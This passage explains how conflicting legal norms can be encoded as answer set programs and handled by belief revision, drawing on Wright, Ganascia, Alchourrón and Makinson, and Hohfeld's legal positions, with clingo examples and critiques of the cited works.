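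The logic also cannot ensure that an authority decides. Wright describes credulous reasoning as requiring exactly one extension, but when no authority has chosen, this requirement can only stop the machine from treating its reasoning as finished. It should not make the machine choose, because Wright wrote in 2018 that the aim was to expose conflicts and avoid resolving them by "programmer fiat", with a public authority stepping in when necessary. A program that takes the first extension it finds would meet the later requirement as worded but defeat that aim.

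Someone also has to decide how widely the judge's choice applies. If the program stores only the conclusion that this girl goes free, it will produce the same two extensions for the next minor who kills, and another judge may choose differently. If it stores a ranking of the two statutes, the next case will have only one outcome. Whether the program may store a ranking depends on the court's powers. In England, a ruling by the Supreme Court of the United Kingdom binds lower courts in later cases. In France, the Civil Code forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case, so a machine that turned one judgment into a permanent ranking would give the judge a power that the code denies her.

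## Writing legal rules as answer set programs

Wright uses answer set programming (ASP) to find the consistent outcomes of conflicting statutes. A programmer writes facts and rules, and a program called a solver finds every consistent outcome they support. These outcomes, called answer sets, serve as extensions. Wright uses the solver clingo, developed by a group at the University of Potsdam.

### Rules, facts and two kinds of negation

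An ASP rule has a head and a body, with the sign `:-`, meaning "if", between them:

```
p :- k, not e.
```

The head is p, and the comma in the body means "and". The rule allows the conclusion p if k holds and nothing establishes e. A rule with no body, such as `k.`, is a fact. A rule with no head is a constraint, which removes outcomes but never adds conclusions. For example, `:- k, e.` excludes every outcome that contains both k and e.

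ASP has two negations. The first, `-p`, means that p is false and needs support like any other conclusion. The second, `not p`, means only that nothing establishes p. Cabalar's slides *Deontic ASP* (2022) illustrate the difference with parking. A driver who follows `park :- not -can_park.` parks unless there is evidence of a prohibition, whereas a driver who follows `park :- can_park.` needs evidence of a permission. On a street without signs, only the first driver parks. If someone then puts up a no-parking sign, that driver has to withdraw the conclusion `park`, so rules with `not` are non-monotonic.

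### From a guess to an answer set

A set of statements is an answer set if it passes the following test:

1. Guess a set of statements that contains no contradiction.
2. Delete every rule whose body contains `not` in front of a statement in the guess. Then delete the `not` conditions from the remaining rules. The result is the reduct.
3. Starting from the facts, apply the rules of the reduct until nothing new follows.
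4. Keep the guess if the consequences are exactly the statements guessed.

The reduct contains no `not`, so step 3 is ordinary if-then reasoning. Step 4 rejects a guess that includes anything unsupported or leaves out anything that follows from the reduct.

In her thesis, Wright works through a program with two rules, `p :- not q.` and `q :- not p.`, which has four possible guesses if we ignore explicit negations.

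| Guess | Reduct | Consequences | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `p.` `q.` | p, q | No |
| p | `p.` | p | Yes |
| q | `q.` | q | Yes |
| p and q | No rules | Nothing | No |

If the guess is p, the rule for q is removed because it contains `not p`. The rule for p loses its condition and becomes a fact, so p follows and the guess is confirmed. The same reasoning applies if the guess is q. Each statement holds as long as the other does not, much like rival rulings in a legal conflict.

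### Five encodings of the minor's case

In Wright's programs for the minor who kills, `k` and `m` are facts, `p` means that the court must punish her, and `-p` means that it must not. The programs do not use the operator O, which causes a problem only if they also have to record whether the court actually punished her.

An obvious way to write the statutes is to give each an exception for the other:

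```
k.  m.
p :- k, not m.
-p :- m, not k.
```

In this encoding, the court punishes killers unless they are minors, and spares minors unless they are killers. Since the accused is both, step 2 deletes both rules, and the only answer set is {k, m}, which contains no ruling. The encoding also misstates the law, since the legislature enacted neither exception.

Wright therefore makes each exception depend on the opposite ruling:

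```
p :- k, not -p.
-p :- m, not p.
```

These are "normal" defaults, and they have two answer sets, {k, m, p} and {k, m, -p}, which match the extensions found by default logic. With only two statutes, anyone can see which one gave way. In a larger program this would be harder to see, and Wright wants the enforceable law to be precise. Her remedy is to give each rule a marker for its exceptions, here x1 for the homicide statute and x2 for the statute on minors:

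```
p :- k, not x1.
-p :- m, not x2.
```

This version has no answer sets. Nothing in the program can establish x1 or x2, so both statutes apply and contradict each other. If we guess x1, the reduct yields -p but does not establish x1, so step 4 rejects the guess.

The markers therefore need rules of their own:

```
a.
x1 :- a, not p.
x2 :- a, not -p.
```

The fact `a` means there is an act to assess. Leaving out `k`, `m` and `a`, the three answer sets are now `{x2, p}`, `{x1, -p}` and `{x1, x2}`. In `{x2, p}` the statute on minors gives way, and in `{x1, -p}` the homicide statute does. In `{x1, x2}` both give way, and again there is no ruling.

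Because a court has to decide, Wright adds a constraint to remove that outcome:

```
ruling :- p.
ruling :- -p.
:- not ruling.
```

Two answer sets remain, each with a ruling and a marker for the overridden statute. ASP ordinarily yields only sceptical conclusions from its answer sets, so Wright uses the solver just to list the sets, and the code does not choose between them.

Without the ruling constraint, the markers allow a rule to give way even when nothing conflicts with it. Normal defaults don't allow this, although *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* describes the markers as reproducing their behaviour while making the exceptions explicit. If the accused is an adult, m is no longer a fact, and the only outcome under normal defaults is that the court must punish her. With the markers but without the constraint, there is also an outcome in which the homicide statute gives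 way. The constraint therefore forces a decision when rules conflict and keeps uncontested rules in force.

A marker can also appear when its rule never applied. In the adult's case, x2 appears in every answer set even though the statute on minors did not apply to her, because x2 shows only that the program did not reach that statute's conclusion. Replacing `a` with each rule's own condition gives `x1 :- k, not p.` and `x2 :- m, not -p.`, so that a marker appears only when its rule applies but the program does not reach the rule's conclusion.

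### A shooting in self-defence

Wright's larger example has separate terms for duties and permissions. Someone intentionally shoots and kills a person, after being attacked and trying to retreat. One rule forbids murder, and another permits force in self-defence. The rule against murder is:

```
ob(-A) :- murder(A), not qual(r1(A)).
```

The capital letter is a variable, which the solver replaces with each act in the case. If A is a murder and the rule does not give way, there is a duty not to do A. Other rules define murder and self-defence by their legal elements, and further rules prevent an act from being both forbidden and permitted in the same answer set. The program has two answer sets. In one, the shooting is forbidden and the self-defence rule gives way. In the other, the shooting is permitted and the murder rule gives way.

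Criminal law resolves this conflict by justifying a killing that would otherwise be murder if it meets the elements of self-defence. Wright adds that exception to the murder rule, which leaves only the answer set that permits the shooting. The exception comes from established law, so the programmer has not decided anything on her own authority. The output is still awkward for a lawyer, because it lists the shooting as both murder and permissible. Changing the name of the murder predicate to "intentional killing" would avoid this.

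The murder rule keeps its general marker so that other defences can defeat the rule later. In the thesis, Wright changes the facts so that the shooter did not retreat but was too terrified to understand what she was doing. Self-defence now fails, but a new rule excuses killings by the insane, and the program again has two answer sets. If a court accepts the excuse, a programmer adds it to the murder rule as another explicit exception. The rule grows much as case law does, and each exception can be traced to a decision.

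### The witness who lies to save a life

Wright's thesis also applies the method to an essay in which Kant answers Benjamin Constant about lying to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Wright reads the essay as a defence of a legal duty to be truthful in official declarations, such as testimony in court. On that reading there is hardly a conflict, because the opposing duty to prevent harm is ethical and gives way to law. To create one for the program, she supposes that the law also contains rules of "philanthropy", meaning here the prevention of harm to others. The three rules are that:

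- a witness must tell the truth (T);
- a person may lie to prevent harm (M);
- a person must lie to prevent harm (L).

Any combination of these rules might give way, so there are eight possibilities.

| Rules that give way | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Contradiction |
| T | The witness must lie |
| M | Contradiction |
| L | Contradiction |
| T and M | Impossible, because a duty to lie implies a permission to lie |
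| T and L | The witness may lie |
| M and L | The witness must tell the truth |
| All three | No ruling |

The answer sets are the three outcomes with a consistent ruling. If a court holds that philanthropy never excuses perjury, a programmer adds that exception to both M and L, and only the duty to tell the truth remains. Alternatively, the programmer can write T without any marker, so that nothing can defeat it. Wright considers this closer to Kant, who thought civil society depends on this duty. A programmer can do this only for rules that cannot conflict with one another, because two indefeasible rules in conflict leave no answer set.

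### Ganascia's earlier program

The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia had already modelled the dispute between Kant and Constant. In *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming* (2007), he set out to compute the consequences of different ethical theories so readers could compare them. A companion paper, *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (2007), includes programs for Aristotle, Kant and Constant.

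The Aristotelian program compares the worst consequences of each action and chooses the least unjust. The Kantian program applies the speaker's policy to everyone, treats anyone whose policy is to lie as untrustworthy, and rules out a society in which nobody can trust anyone. The speaker must therefore tell the truth, even to the murderer. In Constant's program, people owe the truth only to those who deserve it, so the speaker lies.

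Wright objects that Ganascia mixes ethical principles with quasi-legal rules and ignores the priority of law over private ethical judgment. She also argues that the Aristotelian and Kantian answer sets merely reflect the programmer's choices. Ganascia concedes part of this. If the Aristotelian program treats both lying and murder as bad without ranking them, the agent tells the truth in half the answer sets and lies in the other half. Adding a line that ranks murder as worse than lying removes every answer set in which the agent tells the truth, and Ganascia writes that nothing in the framework justifies that line.

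Wright's thesis gives a different account of the Aristotelian results, in which all the answer sets require the truth when the program does not count murder among the things that lying is worse than. The companion paper uses a slightly different program, but its results suggest that exempting murder should favour lying, so Wright's report may be a slip.

Her own programs also depend on the programmer's choices, such as the three rules about testimony and the definition of philanthropy. The difference is that her program lists the remaining rulings without ranking them, so a court can see its options. But the list will not include a ruling that the programmer never made possible, so the rules must come from authoritative sources.

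### One ruling does not settle two disputes

Wright's constraint requires a ruling but does not specify on what. Suppose the police have also seized the girl's phone. One rule requires the court to return property to its owner, and another forbids it to release evidence before an appeal. If we encode this dispute in the same way as the first, each can end in a yes, a no or no ruling, so there are nine combinations. The constraint removes only the one in which the court decides nothing. Of the eight that remain, four settle both disputes, two settle only whether the girl goes to prison, and two settle only what happens to the phone.

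The result is worse for an adult killer, who can go unpunished in an answer set even though no rule protects her. A ruling about her phone satisfies the constraint, so nothing keeps the homicide statute in force.

The output printed in Wright's thesis shows the flaw. In her program for the driver of a runaway trolley, one of the three answer sets forbids staying on course but contains no ruling on turning. That set still satisfies the constraint because it contains at least one ruling.

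The repair is to name each dispute and require a ruling on it:

```
dispute(punishment) :- k.
dispute(punishment) :- m.
settled(punishment) :- p.
settled(punishment) :- -p.
:- dispute(D), not settled(D).
```

The program needs four similar lines for the phone, but the final constraint already covers every dispute. Four answer sets then remain for the girl, and each settles both questions. Two remain for the adult, and in both the court must punish her.

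The repair also handles cases that no rule covers. Wright notes that the original constraint leaves the program with no answer set if no ruling is available. In the repaired version, a dispute arises only when the facts satisfy a relevant rule's condition, so an unregulated act raises no dispute and needs no ruling.

### Inheritance rules that do not run

The 2023 paper prints three lines for inferences such as the one from a duty to punish to a duty to incarcerate: `ob(A) :- ob(B), -A.`, `ob(A) :- ob(B), B.` and `A :- B.` These are not valid clingo code. As Cabalar and Moar explain in *deolingo*, which presents a deontic extension of clingo, atomic formulas consist of predicates, and every variable in a rule must occur in a positive predicate in the rule's body. `A :- B.` has variables where there should be predicates. The solver would reject the lines, so the program as printed cannot have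 produced the printed answer sets. The complete programs in the thesis omit these lines.

The lines might be templates for a programmer to fill in. With A as incarceration and B as punishment, the court must incarcerate the girl if it must punish her and either has punished her or is known not to have incarcerated her. Before sentencing, the program may contain neither fact, so it may fail to derive the duty when the court needs to know about it. If A and B could stand for any acts, the second template would make every act obligatory as soon as anyone fulfilled a duty.

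A programmer can avoid all this by writing one line for each known implication, such as `ob(incarcerate) :- ob(punish).` The programmer then doesn't have to encode the general principle of inheritance, but does have to list the implications that matter.

### How quickly the outcomes multiply

Each defeasible rule may or may not give way, so n rules have 2ⁿ combinations, or more than a billion for 30 rules. The solver eliminates most of them. The table shows how many answer sets remain when each dispute is between two opposed rules and independent of the others.

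| Disputes | Combinations of rules giving way | Answer sets without the constraint | Answer sets with Wright's constraint | Answer sets that settle every dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 243 | 242 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 59,049 | 59,048 | 1,024 |

With ten disputes, fewer than 2% of the answer sets that pass Wright's constraint settle every dispute. There are still 1,024 of these, too many for anyone to read usefully, but a judge can answer ten separate questions. An interface should therefore present independent disputes separately and combine only those in which one ruling affects another.

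The search can also be slow. *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation* (Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, 2023) shows that deciding whether a deontic program has any answer set is NP-complete if no rule has alternatives in its head. A computer can check a proposed answer set quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. In practice, solvers are often fast because they discard many guesses at once.

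### Later deontic programs

Other researchers have since developed different ways of writing norms in ASP. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) states obligations as constraints, which exclude any outcome that violates them. This is simple, and the paper uses it on puzzles about contrary-to-duty obligations. But if we write both statutes about the minor as strict constraints, together they exclude every outcome, whether the court punishes her or spares her. The program then has no answer set, so the court has no alternatives to compare.

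Weak constraints, which an outcome can violate for a penalty, avoid this problem. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) gives each constraint a weight and a priority level. The solver minimises the total weight of the violated constraints at the highest level, then at the next level down, and so on. In one of the paper's examples, a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child has an emergency. The duty to help the child has the higher priority level, so the only answer set contains that duty.

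If the two statutes about the minor have the same level and weight, punishing her violates one constraint, sparing her violates the other, and making no ruling violates both. The solver therefore keeps exactly the two definite rulings, without needing Wright's constraint. This also works for several independent disputes, because leaving any of them open adds another violation.

But adding up costs can create priorities that nobody enacted. Suppose a firearms statute repeats the requirement to punish killers, and a programmer gives the repeated rule the same weight. Sparing the girl now violates two constraints and punishing her violates only one, so the solver drops the outcome in which she goes free. The legislature may not have intended this ranking. The levels and weights therefore need legal authority, as any other priority rule does.

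Hatschka and colleagues also require every obligatory act in an answer set to take place. This suits an agent choosing what to do, but works poorly for recording what a court did wrong. The logic of Cabalar and colleagues is better for that because it treats "p happened", "p is obligatory" and "p is forbidden" as three separate statements. It allows p to be both obligatory and forbidden only if the program contains information on whether p happened. Their example is a fence that one norm forbids and another requires. Until someone decides whether to build it, the conflict is a dilemma and the program has no answer set. Once someone builds the fence, or it is known that nobody will, an answer set records both norms and which one was violated.

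Applied to the minor, the logic has no answer set before the court acts. Afterwards it shows that the court violated the statute on minors if it punished her and the homicide statute if it spared her. It can also represent both of Wright's levels with small changes:

- For the law as enacted, leave out the restriction on dilemmas. The single answer set then contains both the duty to punish and the prohibition.
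- For the law as enforced, restore the restriction and let each statute apply unless the opposite ruling holds. The two definite rulings then appear as separate answer sets.

Keeping duties separate from facts makes this possible. Wright's short encodings use `p` only for the duty, so they cannot record what the court did.

The logic is weaker on duties that leave a choice. It treats "Smith must fight or perform alternative service" as "Smith must fight, or Smith must perform alternative service". Each answer set then imposes one particular duty, although the law leaves the choice to him. The result is correct if he is also forbidden to fight, because the restriction on dilemmas then removes the answer set in which he must fight, leaving the duty to perform alternative service.

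In *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) combine this approach with temporal ASP, which can represent how obligations change over time. Deadlines require something like this, since a debtor who must pay by Friday is not yet in breach on Thursday.

Cabalar and Moar have made the logic usable in clingo and added explanations in ordinary language. Each explanation is a tree that traces a duty back to the rules and facts behind it. For the minor, such a tree could trace the duty to punish back to the homicide statute and the killing. It would not show why that statute prevailed, because the judge chose between the answer sets after the solver had found them. The reason would appear in the tree only if someone entered the judgment as an explicit exception to the statute on minors and included its source in the annotation.

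## Revising the laws instead of overriding them

When one of Wright's answer set programs spares the young killer, the homicide statute stays in the program but is overridden in her case. A legislature would be more likely to amend the statute to exclude minors. Belief revision, the theory of such changes, aims to keep a set of sentences consistent while losing as little of it as possible.

### A problem about repeal

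The theory began with a legal puzzle, which Carlos Alchourrón and the logician David Makinson took up in 1981. Suppose one regulation counts kiosks as shops and another requires shops to close on Sundays. Parliament then repeals the duty of kiosks to close on Sundays. That duty follows only from the two regulations together, so someone has to cut back one of them, but the repeal doesn't specify which.

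Alchourrón and Makinson studied how a ranking of the norms could determine which ones to give up, starting with the lowest. *Why Was Alchourrón Afraid of Snakes?* (Maranhão 2006) quotes Alchourrón's later remark that lawyers often overlook this choice because they call the result a reasonable interpretation. In 1985, Alchourrón, Makinson and Peter Gärdenfors published a general theory of revision, known as AGM after their initials.

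### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM applies to a theory K, a set of sentences that already contains everything that follows from it. Cn(X) stands for all the logical consequences of a set X. There are three operations:

- Expansion, K + a, adds the sentence a and its consequences, even if the result is contradictory. It is defined as Cn(K ∪ {a}).
- Contraction, K ÷ a, removes a, along with enough other sentences that a no longer follows.
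- Revision, K * a, adds a and removes whatever would contradict it.

To contract K by a, one finds all the largest subsets of K that do not imply a, selects the best of them, and keeps the sentences that the selected subsets share. The selection reflects somebody's judgment about which sentences are most worth keeping, since logic alone does not determine it.

Revision needs no construction of its own, because the Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines it through contraction:

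K * a = Cn((K ÷ ¬a) ∪ {a})

One first removes the denial of a, then adds a. The basic postulates are as follows.

| Postulate | For contraction | For revision |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result contains all its consequences: K ÷ a = Cn(K ÷ a) | Likewise: K * a = Cn(K * a) |
| Success | The sentence is gone, unless it is a logical truth: a ∉ K ÷ a | The sentence is in: a ∈ K * a |
| Inclusion | Nothing new comes in: K ÷ a ⊆ K | Nothing comes in beyond what expansion would add: K * a ⊆ K + a |
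| Vacuity | If a was not in K, nothing changes: K ÷ a = K | If ¬a was not in K, nothing is lost: K + a ⊆ K * a |
| Extensionality | Equivalent sentences give the same result | Likewise |
| Recovery | Adding a again restores all of K: K ⊆ Cn((K ÷ a) ∪ {a}) | – |
| Consistency | – | The result is consistent, unless a contradicts itself |

AGM adds two further postulates for each operation, which deal with conjunctions.

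### Amending the statutes for the minor

Let r stand for "punishment is obligatory", treated as a statement with no inner structure. The two statutes are k → r and m → ¬r. Here ¬r means only that punishment is not obligatory, but this follows from a prohibition on punishing if duties cannot conflict.

The statutes together imply ¬(k ∧ m), that the accused is not a minor who has killed, but the court knows that she is. By the Levi identity, it must contract K by ¬(k ∧ m) before adding the facts. If k, m and r are the only statements considered, K has exactly two largest subsets that do not imply ¬(k ∧ m). The court can keep either one, or only what they share.

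| Statute that yields | Law after the contraction | Ruling on a minor who has killed |
|---|---|---|
| The statute on minors | k → r and (m ∧ ¬k) → ¬r | Punishment is obligatory |
| The homicide statute | (k ∧ ¬m) → r and m → ¬r | Punishment is not obligatory |
| Both | (k ∧ ¬m) → r and (m ∧ ¬k) → ¬r | None |

These are the same three outcomes that Wright's program gives before she adds the constraint requiring a ruling, but here each one is an amended code that a legislature could enact.

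The qualified rule (k ∧ ¬m) → r survives because K is closed under consequence. The homicide statute implies one rule for killers who are minors and another for killers who are not, and K contains both as separate sentences. The court can therefore drop the rule for minors and keep the other.

A bare list of the two statutes contains no such parts. The largest sublists that do not imply ¬(k ∧ m) contain one statute each, so sparing the girl means deleting the whole homicide statute, and the next adult killer goes unpunished too. The legislature could have avoided this by enacting separate sections for adult and minor killers. Contracting a bare list can therefore give different results for two drafts of the law that have the same meaning.

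Closed theories have the opposite fault of allowing changes that are too small. Suppose the language also has a statement l, "the accused is left-handed". One of the largest subsets now makes the homicide statute yield only to left-handed minors, so the conflict returns when a right-handed minor is accused. This change removes less from the code than a general exception for minors, but no court would accept it. To get the general exception, the court has to select both subsets in which the homicide statute yields, one for each hand, and keep what they share. The court therefore has to know already that handedness is irrelevant.

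The court also has to store the amended law separately from the facts, because a machine that saved only the revised theory would lose the amendment. Once the theory contains the fact that the accused is a minor, every rule about what follows if she is an adult killer becomes trivially true, including the rule that she must be punished and the rule that she need not be.

### Refinement

Maranhão noticed that when Alchourrón resolved conflicts between norms, he did so by qualifying a rule, and proposed an operation that always does this. A function h picks out, for each sentence a, the condition under which a fails. Internal refinement then removes a only under that condition:

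K # a = K ÷ (h(a) → a)

For the homicide statute, a court that wants to spare minors chooses m as the condition and removes m → (k → r), the duty to punish minors who kill. Internal refinement satisfies the postulates for contraction and an additional one, preservation (¬h(a) → a ∈ K # a), which keeps the rule in force wherever the condition is absent, so adult killers must still be punished.

Ordinary contraction gives no such guarantee. If a court contracts K by k → r, the AGM postulates allow it to exempt adult killers and leave the conflict over minors unchanged. But preservation only stops an exception from being too wide, so an exception for left-handed minors satisfies it. Maranhão attributes to Alchourrón the principle that a decision must rest on a property that would count equally in any similar case, so a court cannot acquit John because he is John. That principle doesn't exclude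 handedness, which is a general property, so someone with legal knowledge still has to decide which properties are relevant.

A companion operation, global refinement, also adds the opposite rule under the chosen condition. This is useful when the code doesn't address that condition. Suppose the amended code requires punishment for all adult killers and contains nothing on self-defence. A judge who thinks that people who kill in self-defence should not be punished could add that as a rule, find that it conflicts with the homicide statute, and then qualify the statute. Global refinement does this in one step, limiting the homicide rule to adults who did not act in self-defence and adding a new rule for those who did.

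### Alchourrón's case against defeasible rules

The case of the minor goes back to a 1987 paper by the Finnish philosopher Risto Hilpinen, who thought both statutes could stay as they were because they are consistent in normal cases. Alchourrón replied that a code that gives conflicting answers in some case needs changing, whether or not the conflict depends on special facts. Weakening the logic does not remove the need to decide how to change the code.

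Alchourrón distrusted defeasible logics because they let a lawyer reach consistent answers without changing the text of the code. Suppose a lawyer reports that killers must "normally" be punished but that this girl need not be. The lawyer is describing the law if the legislature made that exception, but helping to make the law if she supplied it herself, and her report looks the same either way. If she has to write out the amended statute, the words "who are not minors" appear in the text, and anyone can ask who authorised them.

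Alchourrón also argued that a defeasible rule cannot allow anyone to infer its conclusion from its stated condition alone. If a court could always infer r from k and the defeasible rule k > r, the rule would imply the ordinary conditional k → r. That implies (k ∧ m) → r, so the accused's age could never defeat the rule. He at first thought that such a rule did not deserve to be called a conditional, but an observation of Makinson's changed his mind.

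On his later account, the condition of a defeasible rule is sufficient only together with unstated assumptions. He wrote fk for k together with its assumptions, and defined k > r as fk ⇒ r, where ⇒ means "necessarily, if … then". If the statute on minors prevails, fk is equivalent to k ∧ ¬m, while fm is simply m. The rules become (k ∧ ¬m) ⇒ r and m ⇒ ¬r, so a court can again infer duties from complete conditions. The operator f obeys counterparts of several revision postulates, such as that fk implies k and that fk is possible whenever k is.

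Critics answered that legal reasoning involves more than stating general rules. Aleksander Peczenik argued that defeasible logics better represent the weighing of reasons, and others pointed to the burden of proof. If the prosecution proves a killing and the defence never mentions an attack, a court may convict without proof that nobody attacked the accused. But if the rule covers only killers who did not act in self-defence, the court cannot apply it until someone establishes that the accused did not.

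Maranhão suggests that the two sides describe different tasks. Defeasible logic suits a court that must apply rules to incomplete facts, and revision suits stating the rules that justify its decision. This seems right, and it means that a machine will still need defaults after the law is amended. A self-driving car cannot prove that no exception applies before it stops at a sign. Alchourrón himself accepted that nobody can write down every exception to a norm. He treated a rule's condition as sufficient until a new case forces a revision.

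His objection has less force against Wright's programs than against defeasible logic in general, because the programs list each exception and a programmer adds the ones that a court has accepted. Adding them is already a revision of the rules by hand. Belief revision doesn't make every choice visible either. As Maranhão concedes, the interpreter contributes by selecting subsets, and a reader of the amended code will not see that selection without examining how the revision was done.

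### Are the two approaches equivalent?

In three works, most recently the 2022 chapter, Wright claims that defeasible logics are formally equivalent to AGM when supplemented by the operator f. She cites Åqvist's 2008 paper, *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions*, but it does not support the claim. Åqvist gives axioms for a logic of norms and a logic of propositions about norms, and proves a translation theorem for the latter, but he discusses neither defeasible reasoning nor AGM. The equivalence appears in Maranhão's article, which Wright also cites. Maranhão traces the form of the operator f to a paper Åqvist published in 1973, which may explain the mistake.

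The result itself is sound under certain conditions. Let K be a closed theory of background assumptions. Then b follows from a by default exactly when b follows by ordinary logic from K * a:

1. The default reasoner selects some of the largest subsets of K that are consistent with a, and accepts b if it follows from a together with each of them.
2. Each subset is closed, so b follows from it and a exactly when it contains a → b.
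3. All the selected subsets contain a → b exactly when the set of sentences they share does.
4. That shared set is K ÷ ¬a. By the Levi identity, adding a to it gives K * a, which therefore contains b.

Step 2 fails for bare lists of rules, which is how Wright defined defaults in 2023. Suppose the statutes on homicide and on minors each also require the court to notify the accused's parents. A default reasoner finds this duty in both extensions. But the two sublists have no statute in common, so a revision that keeps only what they share loses the duty. Even where the equivalence holds, it covers only the conclusions, but Alchourrón's complaint was about whether anyone could see how the law had changed.

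### Wright's changing preference

Wright already wavers between the two approaches in her 2018 thesis. She recommends answer set programming, but her chapter on deontic logic suggests that belief revision may be the most promising way to meet Kant's demand for consistency. Her reason, which she repeats in *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* and the 2022 chapter, is that Kant allows many legitimate codes, so he might prefer a logic that shows a code developing towards the most coherent system of equal freedom. Revision aims to state every rule completely and explicitly, whereas defaults may leave apparently conflicting rules in the code forever, because a separate ranking keeps them from contradicting each other.

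Wright's return to defaults in 2023 partly reflects the difference between two tasks that the 2022 chapter separates, explaining what makes an action right and engineering compliance. The chapter praises non-monotonic systems for their efficient implementations. But the 2023 paper also defends credulous reasoning as the logic of legal conflicts, so Wright seems to have changed her view as well.

Revision is more useful to a legislature because it produces a set of candidate amendments, and the effects of each on other people, such as adult killers, are easy to check. Citizens can also read their duties in the amended text without knowing how a program ranks its rules. Defaults are more useful for a machine in use. When it meets an unforeseen conflict, it can keep both rules, list the possible outcomes and continue to apply the rest of the code. With strict rules, the same conflict produces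 a contradiction, which the machine should not repair by amending the law.

The two can work in sequence. The defaults expose a conflict, a public authority with the power to make general rules decides it, and a programmer then enters the amended statute. If only a French court has decided the conflict, the conflicting statutes have to stay in the code until the legislature acts.

### Changing rules over time

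AGM was designed for sentences that are true or false, and some of its postulates, most clearly recovery, do not suit rules. Suppose parliament removes minors from the homicide statute, leaving a duty to punish killers who are not minors, and later enacts a duty to punish killers who are minors. Treated as sentences, the two provisions imply the original statute, as recovery requires. But a machine may treat them as rules, each of which applies only once someone has established its condition. If the killer's age is unknown, neither rule applies, although the original statute would have.

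Guido Boella, Gabriella Pigozzi and Leendert van der Torre studied this problem by replacing AGM's sentences with rules that pair a condition with an obligation. They concluded in 2016 that results about revising bare lists generally carry over to rules, but results about closed theories are much harder to transfer. This is a problem for the case of the minor, where the qualified rule survived because the theory was closed. A legislature that works with bare lists has to draft the qualification itself.

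Contraction can also be temporary. *Norm-system revision* uses temporary contraction to analyse a general ban with a list of permitted exceptions. The ban applies by default, but when a case fits one of the exceptions, the set of applicable norms contracts to a smaller code for that case. In the next case the ban applies again. Although this is formally a revision, in practice it works like a default rule that gives way to exceptions.

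AGM also leaves out the dates of repeals. Governatori and the legal theorist Antonino Rotolo distinguish abrogation, which ends a norm for the future but leaves its past effects in place, from annulment, which also cancels effects the norm has already had. Suppose a city bans cars from a street in January, fines a driver in March and drops the ban in June. The driver still owes the fine if the ban was abrogated, but may not if it was annulled. Either way, the ban is gone from the current code, so a machine that stores only that code cannot determine whether to collect the fine. It also needs the earlier versions, the dates each was in force, and a record of any later decision that changed their effects.

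## Rights, powers and permissions

The logic in Wright's thesis covers only the simplest kind of duty, written as O in front of a whole sentence. She notes that it leaves out legal powers and immunities, agency, quantification (the logic of "every" and "some"), and the relation between the person who has a duty and the person who can demand its performance.

Justice needs all of these, because on Kant's account whoever acts wrongly wrongs somebody. Suppose a builder abandons a half-finished kitchen. A program that stores only "the builder ought to finish the kitchen" can report a breach, but not that the homeowner may sue, that her neighbour may not, or that only the homeowner can release the builder from the job.

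### Hohfeld's eight positions

The usual vocabulary for such relations comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who complained in 1913 that lawyers used the word "right" for four different things. He paired each of the four with the position it puts someone else in. Suppose Ada offers to sell Ben a plot of land for $10,000, and Ben pays her $100 to keep the offer open for a month.

| Ben has | Ada has | In the example |
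|---|---|---|
| a power | a liability | By accepting, Ben can bind Ada to sell. |
| an immunity | a disability | Ada cannot withdraw the offer during the month. |
| a privilege | no claim | Until he accepts, Ben has no duty to Ada to buy. |
| a claim | a duty | Once he accepts, Ada must transfer the land to him. |

A liability here is only exposure to a change in one's legal position, and it can be welcome. The eight positions also form pairs of opposites. Someone with a privilege has no duty to do the contrary, and someone with an immunity has no liability.

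Ben's power has value even before Ada owes him the land. If the land is worth $15,000, the power to buy it for $10,000 is worth about $5,000.

### Duties to particular people

To formalise a directed duty, one adds two names to the operator. O⟨x,y⟩p means "x owes y that p". Three of Hohfeld's other positions follow by definition:

- y has a claim against x that p: O⟨x,y⟩p
- y has no claim against x that p: ¬O⟨x,y⟩p
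- x has a privilege towards y to do p: ¬O⟨x,y⟩¬p

Wright holds that duties, permissions and claim-rights are all definable from one another, and for directed duties this is correct. But a footnote in her 2022 chapter misplaces a negation when it defines "y has no claim against x that p" as ¬O⟨x,y⟩¬p. Once Ben has accepted, Ada has a duty to transfer the land and no duty to keep it, so on this definition Ben would both have a claim to the transfer and have no claim to it.

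With quantifiers, the same notation can express ownership. Everyone except Ada owes it to her to stay off her land: ∀x(x ≠ a → O⟨x,a⟩¬e(x)), where e(x) means that x enters.

Naming the parties also prevents false contradictions. Suppose Ada contracted with her sister never to sell the land to Ben. She has no privilege towards her sister to sell it to him, but she keeps that privilege towards everyone else. A plain O would reduce these facts to "Ada must not sell" and "Ada may sell".

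But directed duties can also obscure real conflicts. If Ben accepts, Ada owes it to him to make the transfer and owes it to her sister not to. A version of axiom D that applies to one pair of people at a time rules out only contradictory duties to the same person, so it would allow this conflict. It would also allow the conflict over the young killer, if the court owes it to her not to punish her and owes it to the public to punish her. The consistency that Wright demands of enforceable duties therefore has to hold across everyone an agent owes duties to, as it does for Steiner's compossible rights.

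### Why powers need rules of their own

Powers do not follow from these definitions. Before Ben accepts Ada's offer, she has no duty to sell him the land and he has no duty to buy it. The same is true of Carl, a neighbour to whom she has offered nothing. Yet Ben, unlike Carl, can put Ada under a duty by posting a letter.

The conditional duty "if Ben accepts, Ada owes him the land" comes closer to expressing a legal power, but it does not distinguish powers from other ways of creating duties. The rule that a driver who breaks a wall owes compensation has the same form, though the driver is not exercising a legal power. Acceptances have legal effect so that people can change their legal relations on purpose, which is not why drivers owe compensation for broken walls.

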